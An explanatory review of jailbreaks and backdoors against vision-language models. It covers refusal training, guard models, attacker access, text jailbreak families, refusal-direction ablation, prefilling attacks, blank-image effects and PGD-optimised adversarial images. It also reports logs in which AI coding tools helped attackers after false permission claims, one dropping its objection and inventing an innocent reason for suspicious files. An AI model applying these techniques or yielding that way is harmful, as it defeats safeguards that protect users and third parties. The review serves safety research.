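# Jailbreaks and Backdoors Against the Safety Guardrails of Multimodal Models

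## How models are trained to refuse and how they read images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned forms, and operate software from screenshots. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is one kind of guardrail, which is any measure meant to stop harmful output. Other guardrails include written safety instructions and separate filters. A jailbreak is an input designed to make an unmodified model produce output it was trained to refuse. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in the model beforehand and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, activates.

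For example, a developer might want a photo assistant never to read out licence plates. If a user uploads a picture of a street and asks about a parked car, the assistant should give the make and colour but decline if asked for the plate number. The developer can train this rule into the model's weights, include it in an instruction that precedes every conversation, or enforce it with a filter that runs alongside the model. Most products combine these methods.

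### Training a model to refuse

A language model starts as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), training then usually continues in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the network on sample conversations that show ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

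Models learn to refuse from ordinary training examples during fine-tuning. Developers mix harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, into a larger set of normal requests with normal answers, and training raises the probability of every token in the paired reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites experiments from 2023 in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. For the photo assistant, the refusal examples would be street scenes with a question about a license plate and a reply that declines, mixed in with thousands of questions about dogs, menus and holiday photos.

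Preference training then refines the behaviour on answers the model generates. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores an answer's helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* · *s*. An assistant that reads out the plate gets a safety score near 0, so its reward is near 0 however helpful the answer is. A flat "no" is safe but gets a low reward because *h* is low. A reply that declines to give the plate number but describes the car can score well on both. OpenAI's earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, an approach Yuan and colleagues found brittle when the purpose of a request was hidden.

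How often a model refuses depends on the training method and on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) measured this for a milder kind of refusal, declining to answer when the picture does not contain the answer. Plain fine-tuning on examples and one preference method, ORPO, brought refusal rates to between 84% and 95% in one test condition. Another preference method, DPO, reached 89% on one VLM but only 31% on another. Some replies also mixed a refusal with an answer, as if the photo assistant apologized and then gave the plate number. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined the internals of three text-only models and found that the training method also changes how the network computes a refusal. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits. None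 of the three methods they tried met all of these goals.

The written instruction is the easiest guardrail to change, since a developer can edit it in a minute without retraining the model. But it is only text, and NIST points out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The rule about licence plates therefore reaches the model in the same stream as whatever the user types or uploads.

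### Guard models before and after the main model

A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It can block a request before it reaches the main model or withhold a finished answer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains guards to judge three things: the image alone, the request that image and text make together, and the response in the context of the image and request. For the photo assistant, a street scene and the question "What does it say?" are each harmless alone, but together they may be a request for a plate number. If the check on the request misses this, a check on the response may still catch it, because the number now appears in plain text.

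Many of the earlier guards handle only text and would judge the question without the picture. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Nvidia that handles both text and images. It is a small VLM, with 4 billion parameters, and it labels prompts, images and responses in 12 languages. On two benchmarks of unsafe image-and-text requests, it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching unsafe items and penalises false alarms. The best competitor, the general model that Nvidia had started from, scored 0.68. The guard took 76 milliseconds to judge an image with text. It wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless charts, diagrams and documents, and scanned documents caused the most trouble. On text alone, a specialised text guard did somewhat better.

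A guard adds a little delay and some false alarms, but an attacker then has to get past a second model. The guard helps less if both models fail on the same inputs. NIST warns that guards can themselves be attacked and that their failures may coincide with those of the model they monitor.

### From pixels to an answer

A VLM usually consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a typical design, used in a small VLM for Spanish-language cybersecurity work. The encoder, which is public and widely used, treats a 384 by 384 pixel image as a grid of 27 by 27 patches, 729 in all, and outputs 1,152 numbers for each. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so a licence plate 70 pixels wide would span five or six of them.

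The projector, a much smaller network, converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, here 2,048 numbers. The 729 converted vectors then take the image's place in the token sequence, with the vectors for the user's words around them. From there on, the language model handles an image vector like any other token's vector, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for a different model, Qwen2.5-VL.

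Designs vary in the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, which shortens the sequence. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, so some visual information enters after the input layer.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Call the image *I*, the text *x* (the developer's instruction and the user's question together) and the answer *y*, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, writes the probability of the whole answer as

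$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the text and the answer so far. One token comes out, joins the answer, and the step repeats. Suppose the user asks for the plate number and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 as the first token. A refusal will almost certainly follow, but only because training made it likely. No separate switch turns refusal on. The image *I* appears in every factor of the product, so a change in the pixels can change the probability of "Sorry" just as a change in the question can.

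Fine-tuning uses the same quantity, adjusting the weights to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, I)$ averaged over examples that each contain an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a target answer $y$. Backdoors exploit the fact that this loss has the same form for captions, refusals and examples planted by an attacker.

### The space that words and images share

Researchers call the space of vectors in which the language model receives both words and image pieces the embedding space. Measurements by Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, suggest that a patch showing a dog does not simply land on the word "dog" in this space. They joined a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters between them. They then compared the average image vector with the average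 text vector by cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The similarity rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, near the end of the network.

Image vectors therefore enter the same space as word vectors but in a different region, and the two converge only as the layers process them. But a simple classifier applied to the projector's output could already separate an object's patches from the background with high accuracy, and all the later layers together improved that accuracy very little. The frozen language model also used the image vectors, scoring 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with pictures.

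Image input is useful to attackers because it is continuous. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas text has to come from a fixed vocabulary. NIST notes that this continuity lets optimisation methods work on images directly.

### Which parts are trained and which are frozen

A frozen part keeps its weights unchanged while the others learn. Lee and colleagues froze everything except the projector. The same was true of BLIP-2, an influential earlier design that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as two frozen models joined by a trained bridge. A common recipe today has more steps. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers start with a finished vision encoder and a finished language model, train only the connector between them, then train all the parts on instructions with images, and sometimes add reinforcement learning. A few teams instead introduce images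 during the language model's first training, but this takes far more image-and-text data.

LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in much of the attack research, falls between the two. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) followed its recipe, training the projector alone on 558,000 image-text pairs and then the projector and language model together on 665,000 instruction examples. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, which BackdoorVLM calls common practice. Qwen3-VL's training also started with the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, but then updated all three parts on roughly a trillion more.

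These choices affect safety in two ways. A frozen language model keeps the refusal behaviour it learned from text, but that training did not include image vectors, and adding an image can weaken the refusal. A frozen encoder is usually a public file that many products share, so anyone can download and study it, even without access to the rest of the product.

### How a jailbreak differs from a backdoor

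Jailbreaks and backdoors differ first in when the attacker acts. To jailbreak the photo assistant, an attacker sends it a crafted question or picture while it is in use. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training or before the developer downloads the model, and it takes effect only when the trigger appears, perhaps months later.

A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user who asks about a plate still gets the usual refusal. A backdoor is in the weights, and every copy of the model carries it. For example, a backdoored assistant might refuse to read plates in every photo except those that contain a certain visual pattern. Such a pattern is called a visual trigger. Other triggers consist of words in the question.

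For a developer, the most important difference between a jailbreak and a backdoor is whether an ordinary safety test would find it. Such a test sends the model a list of forbidden requests and counts the refusals. If the list includes jailbreaks, or inputs close to them, the test can expose the weakness, because it is always present in the unmodified model. A backdoor stays hidden unless the testers happen to include the trigger. BackdoorVLM measured this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted, in this case compliance with harmful requests. The original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of them. After fine-tuning on data of which the attacker controlled about 1%, it complied with 0.0% when the trigger, a piece of text, was absent and 99.7% when it was present. For Qwen2.5-VL the figures were 7.5%, 1.1% and 100.0%. Without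 the trigger, both backdoored models complied less often than the originals, so an ordinary test would have rated them safer.

The literature sometimes uses "jailbreak" for attacks that are also backdoors. BackdoorVLM lists "jailbreak" as one of five things a backdoor can do, and NIST describes a planted phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. In both cases someone altered the model first, so both are backdoors in the sense used here. A person who holds the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, which fits neither term because it needs no crafted input or trigger.

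### What the two main measurements leave open

An ASR is the fraction of attack attempts that succeed. If testers show the photo assistant 200 doctored street scenes and it reads out the plate in 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) notes that the figure depends on telling refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion apart, and its experiments used an automatic judge that was checked against human labels. One judge might count half a plate number, or a wrong one given with confidence, as a success, while another might count it as a failure. Training like OpenAI's, which rewards partial help, should produce more of these in-between answers. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the requests and the judge were the same.

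Backdoor researchers need to measure the ASR both with and without the trigger. They also need to measure clean performance, which is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants this to stay high because users might notice if a photo assistant suddenly described cars badly. In the BackdoorVLM experiment with LLaVA-1.5, the score on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 76.7 to 75.3, a drop few users would notice. However, the first score comes from the model before any fine-tuning, so the difference combines the effect of the poisoned examples with that of the other training data. The effect of the other data can be large. Qwen2.5-VL's captioning score rose from 37.6 to more than 136 after the attack. The metric is sensitive to the format and style of captions, which fine-tuning had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the model got better at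 understanding images.

### Four attackers and their access

NIST classifies attacks on text-generating models by what the attacker can control. It lists four kinds of control, each corresponding to a different type of person.

| Attacker | What they control | When they act | With the photo assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The text and images they send | During use | Uploads a crafted street photo with a question |
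| Third party who supplies an image | An image that reaches someone else's model | During use | Posts a picture that another person's assistant later opens |
| Contributor of training data | Some of the training examples | Before release | Adds captioned photos to a collection the developer will use |
| Publisher of model weights | The whole model | Before release | Offers a ready-made photo assistant as a free download |

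The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user. A third party has a harder task because they don't control the question and often can't see the answer, and their victim may be the user rather than the developer. Someone who contributes training data needs no contact with the developer. NIST gives the example of datasets published as lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Someone who publishes a model has the most power because they can choose the data, the training procedure and the final weights. NIST cites research in which backdoors in published models survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

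A contributor or publisher who plants a backdoor must also get its trigger to the model in use. This normally means acting later as a user or image supplier, or counting on someone else to do so. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes an exception, in which the backdoor activates whenever the conversation turns to a certain object, so nobody has to insert a trigger.

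Separately from what they control, attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access lies in between and is common with VLMs, because a closed product may contain a public vision encoder. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mixed several. Anyone can also develop an attack on an open model, with white-box access, and then try it on a closed one. Whether this succeeds depends on how well the attack transfers between the two models.

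## Why refusal fails against some prompts, and how an added image can weaken it

Jailbreaks began with text-only models, and attackers later adapted many of the same ideas to VLMs. The text attacks show general weaknesses in refusal, which helps explain why adding an image can make refusal less likely.

### Families of text jailbreak

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods. In role play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a fictional character who would not refuse. With false authority, the attacker claims a status that would make the request legitimate; a user of the photo assistant might say they are a police officer. Encoding disguises a request with a cipher, odd spelling or letters drawn out of symbols. In a long conversation, the attacker approaches the goal through a series of questions that each look harmless. All of these methods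 need only black-box access.

Some jailbreaks add an automatically optimised string to the end of a harmful request. A program searches for a string, often meaningless to a person, that makes the model more likely to comply. The best-known search method uses the gradients of an open model, and it is unclear how well the resulting strings work on closed models.

Success rates vary widely between models. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the most capable models. A popular role-play prompt had an ASR of 75% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. An encoding attack reached 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one method worked on each model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues,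 2024) gives ASRs for optimised strings of 34.5% on the open model Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B.

### What real attackers type

People who misuse models in practice seem to need little of this. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that most of the models were closed. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Usually the attacker just said they had permission, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the systems they targeted. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. A few split a risky job across several sessions and files.

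In one log, a model objected that a mass mailing would deceive people who had never signed up with the sender. The attacker replied that the addresses belonged to former users. The attacker's files contradicted this, but the model withdrew its objection and supplied an innocent explanation for the suspicious file names. Another model had already written the basic attack tool when it started to resist, after a user's "stress test" turned out to involve almost 2,000 Android televisions.

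The logs don't include a success rate, and they may leave out more skilled attackers because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. They also concern hacking, where professional testers make the same requests and truthfully say they have permission, which a model can't check. Plain assertions might work much less well for a request that has no legitimate version.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

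Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One, which they call "competing objectives", arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, a false claim of permission can do this by making it seem more appropriate to help.

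To test the idea, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer to each of the 32 harmful requests with an enthusiastic phrase. It complied with seven (22%). When the required opening was a neutral greeting, it complied with 6%, compared with 3% when the requests had no added instruction. When given rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, it complied with 25%, and when those rules were reversed, it complied with none. The sample is small, but in both comparisons the content of the instruction mattered, not just its presence.

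The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model's pretraining covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read and answer encoded requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of them, mostly because it couldn't decode the text. 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because each new ability gives safety training more to cover.

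This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, as a prominent hypothesis and the specific causes as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes a more direct test of mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. The 2023 results include a similar case. Three techniques succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used separately against Claude v1.3, and on 66% when used together, which is more than their sum. But two of the three exploit competing objectives, so the result doesn't isolate either weakness.

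### Dependence on the first few tokens

The enthusiastic opening worked for a reason that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined more closely. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, that of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* splits into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

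Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The photo assistant would then almost always begin with "Sorry", but if some other word came first, little would stop it from reading out the plate.

Qi and colleagues found several signs that this had happened in Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the version of Llama-2 without safety training begin its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The next-token probabilities of the versions with and without safety training also differed strongly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

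An attacker who controls the start of the reply can exploit this. Anyone running an open model has that control, and some commercial services also offered it at the time. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful continuation in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. Further training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal cut these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. On the same requests, the attack success rate of optimised strings fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%, so their success seems to depend on more than the opening tokens.

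Later work supports the finding about training but also finds that the model's internal signal of harm persists even when it no longer stops the output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 after a standard preference method and 9.0 after training in stages, so developers can change how far into an answer the suppression extends. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly the model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

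### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the signal behind refusal in the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then removed whatever part of an activation *a* lay along this direction:

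$$a' = a - (\hat{r} \cdot a)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is *r* scaled to length 1. They did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Normally these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without this one direction they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding *r* had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

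Someone with access to the model's weights can make the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues call this a jailbreak, although it changes the model rather than the input. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of requests on one benchmark. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without its default safety instruction but only 22.6% with it, so the instruction still provided some protection.

The direction *r* may also help explain how optimised strings work, though this evidence comes from one string in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The string reduced the signal along *r* to about the level seen with a harmless request. The parts of the network that contribute most to that signal attended to the string instead of the request.

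Researchers have since found similar directions in newer models and in VLMs. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted them from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) strengthened and weakened refusal signals in three VLMs without changing the image, and refusals rose and fell accordingly.

The claim that only one direction controls refusal has held up less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as safety, lack of ability and unclear questions, and found that they differ. Pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, but removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that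 a model represents "this is harmful" separately from "refuse this". A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the signal of harm remains.

### What a blank image does to refusal

An attacker can fill an image with harmful text or with pixels optimised to defeat refusal. To isolate the effect of simply having an image, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, none of which mentions an image. They tested 17 open VLMs, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

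If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, signal detection theory gives two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. *d′* measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and *c* is the threshold for refusing. A lower *c* means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

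The white image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models more willing to answer in seven and stricter in ten.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, text only → with white image | Harmless requests refused, text only → with white image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% |
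| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Mixed" version | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |

In the "Clean" LLaVA, *c* rose by 0.85 while *d′* barely changed, meaning the model distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before but refused both less often. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white image in most settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison, so a longer input usually can't explain it. An attacker needs only black-box access to use a blank image, which contains nothing for an image filter to detect. However, the experiments did not include such filters.

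Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends mainly on the text. A month later, Zhang and colleagues called that conclusion incorrect. The measurements conflict less than this suggests, because the text determines refusal in clear cases and an image can change the outcome in borderline ones. Across Li's ten VLMs, changing a harmful request to a harmless one lowered refusal by at least 78 percentage points, while adding a blank image changed it by ten points at most. But Li and colleagues chose 472 harmful requests that models refuse very reliably, so a shift in the refusal threshold would be hard to detect. Zhang's requests include many borderline ones. In both studies, Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter with a blank image.

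### Does visual training erode earlier safety training?

One explanation for weaker refusal is that the language model loses some of its safety training when developers teach it to use images. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this happens when the new training contains no safety examples, and that the model loses more of it when developers update more of its parameters.

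Harmless training can have this effect. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training had almost no effect on Gemma. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned the VLM Gemma3-4B on harmful examples from a narrow field. It then scored 70.7 for misalignment on tests with images and 41.2 on text alone. Their training data was deliberately harmful, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary visual training, but it shows that a text-only test can miss much of the damage.

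Erosion cannot fully explain the blank-image results. The "Clean" LLaVA refuses 61.8% of harmful requests in text but only 29.3% when a blank image is attached, even though its weights are the same in both cases. Erosion might explain why the text-only rate is so low, but something about the image must account for the further drop.

Visual training has not erased VLMs' general ability to refuse. Li and colleagues found between 48 and 130 neurons in each of ten VLMs that help produce refusals of harmful text. Silencing these neurons cut refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average.

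### Does an image move the model away from where it learned to refuse?

Image vectors enter the embedding space away from word vectors, so they might push the VLM's activations into a region where the refusal it learned from text works poorly. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) tested this by training simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using activations from text-only requests. On requests with images, the classifiers' accuracy in the middle layers dropped by about 30 points to roughly 60%. The classifiers labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests safe. However, they were not trained on activations from images, so some of the errors may come from the classifiers rather than the VLM.

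*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the same kind of shift by how far an image moves the activation along the refusal direction towards "permissible". *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) tries to remove the cause of the shift by reducing the gap between image and text vectors during the model's early visual training. It finds that this makes existing safety methods up to 18.2% more effective.

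The strongest evidence that the shift matters comes from experiments that changed it directly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average change that a white image makes to one activation in Qwen3-VL-8B, at the last token before the answer. Adding this change to the activation for 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the same requests included the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

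In this model, however, the image moved the activation towards refusal. The 2025 papers describe a shift towards "safe", which fits the seven settings that became more willing to answer but not the ten that became stricter. The refusal signal also did not move in two of the five models that Zhang and colleagues examined, even though those models' refusals changed.

Most of the models in the study read the image after the request. They process tokens in order, so the image can't change how the request was encoded. It can only affect what comes after it, including the point where the answer begins. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking later tokens from attending to the image reduced refusals of 100 harmless requests from 82 to 55, most of the way to the 46 for text alone.

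### Did the safety data contain too few images?

Mismatched generalisation is a simpler possible cause. If nearly all of a model's refusal examples were text, it had little chance to learn refusal with images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for requests to locate something in a picture. In two VLMs, a harmful request to locate something produced activations more like those of a harmless request than a matching harmful question about a picture did. In one model, adding refusal examples moved the harmful requests from 0.08 to 0.49 on a scale towards refusal, but moved harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11. The requests to locate something and the questions both came with images, so the models had lacked refusal examples for the locating task.

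Results from two versions of LLaVA-1.5 suggest that safety data can reverse the effect of an image. A white image made the "Mixed" version, which was trained on a set of safety examples with pictures called VLGuard, stricter, but it made the "Clean" version, trained without VLGuard, more compliant. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models trained on VLGuard refused harmless instructions more often with a white image than in text alone. A model trained on images paired mostly with refusals may learn to treat any image as a reason to refuse, while one trained on images paired only with ordinary questions may learn to treat them as a reason to comply.

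That would explain why images push different models in different directions, but nobody has tested it across the 17 models, whose developers rarely publish their safety data. It also can't be the whole explanation, because a white image made InternVL3.5-8B more likely to answer when its reasoning was off and slightly less likely when its reasoning was on, even though the weights, and therefore the training data, were the same.

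## Images changed pixel by pixel to defeat refusal

A blank image makes some VLMs refuse less and others refuse more, and the attacker can't choose which. Adversarial images, whose pixels are optimised to change a model's output, give the attacker that control. With white-box access, researchers have used them to defeat refusal in nearly every VLM they have tried. It is much less clear whether adversarial images threaten closed models, because the attacker has to build the image on one model and use it on another.

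### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker has a street photo *I*, a question *x* asking for the plate number, and an answer *y*\* that the photo assistant would normally refuse to give. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that makes this answer as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(y^{*} \mid x, I+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

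Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one pixel value and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss by adjusting the weights instead of the image.

A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each with 256 levels. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1, so one level is 1/255. A bound of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, which is hard to see. The bound matters most when someone other than the attacker will look at the picture. A user who uploads a doctored photo to attack the assistant directly doesn't need to hide the changes and can use any pixels.

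According to Jain and colleagues, the usual way to solve this problem with white-box access is projected gradient descent (PGD). A program feeds the image and question through the model and works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the chosen answer more likely. It moves every value a small step in that direction. If a value is now more than ε from the original, the program moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". It repeats the process with the new image, often hundreds or thousands of times.

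The attacker seldom needs to specify a whole harmful answer. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the model's answer, so an image that makes a compliant opening likely can be enough. The attacker can also optimise one image on the summed loss over many requests and answers. If that works, the result is a "universal" image, which weakens refusal for all of those requests and often for others not used in the optimisation.

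### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

A toy model shows how tiny changes to many pixel values can add up. Suppose the model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results, and is more likely to comply when the score is higher. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, so no single value has much effect on the score.

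The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the score up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47$$

If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12$$

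The two images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one changes the score almost 400 times as much. This is why grain from a cheap camera has little effect on the score, while optimised noise of the same strength can change it a lot.

A shift of 47 is large if the score is the log-odds of complying. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 then has a score of about -2.9. An aligned change of one brightness level per value raises the score by 5.9, which cuts the probability of "Sorry" to about 0.05. Real VLMs aren't linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes, and PGD recomputes it at every step for this reason.

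Text can't be changed in such small steps. A gradient can only indicate which replacement words might help, so a program has to try many of them. There are also far fewer possible texts than images. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023, an image takes up 32 token positions. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 10^362,507 images could fill those positions, compared with 10^128 texts drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

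### The first experiments, in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested whether one image could weaken refusal in general. They used PGD to alter an image so that MiniGPT-4 became more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, mostly insults aimed at particular groups. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests not used in the optimisation, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand.

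| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, bound 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text of the same length | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The effect extended well beyond insults. The image made the model more willing to explain how to commit a crime, although none of the 66 sentences did so. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which a few examples are enough to find an input that adapts a frozen model to a new task. Here the new task was to behave like a model without safety training. An image that works on many requests also resembles a backdoor's trigger, although nobody has altered the model.

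In the first row of the table, MiniGPT-4 complied with between a fifth and a half of the requests when it saw an ordinary picture, so its refusal was already weak. The bounded image raised compliance by 10 to 35 percentage points. A version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat was a stricter test, because Llama-2-Chat had some of the strongest safety training of any open model at the time. The share of this model's continuations of provocative text that were toxic rose from 9.2% with no attack to 52.3% with an image optimised against it.

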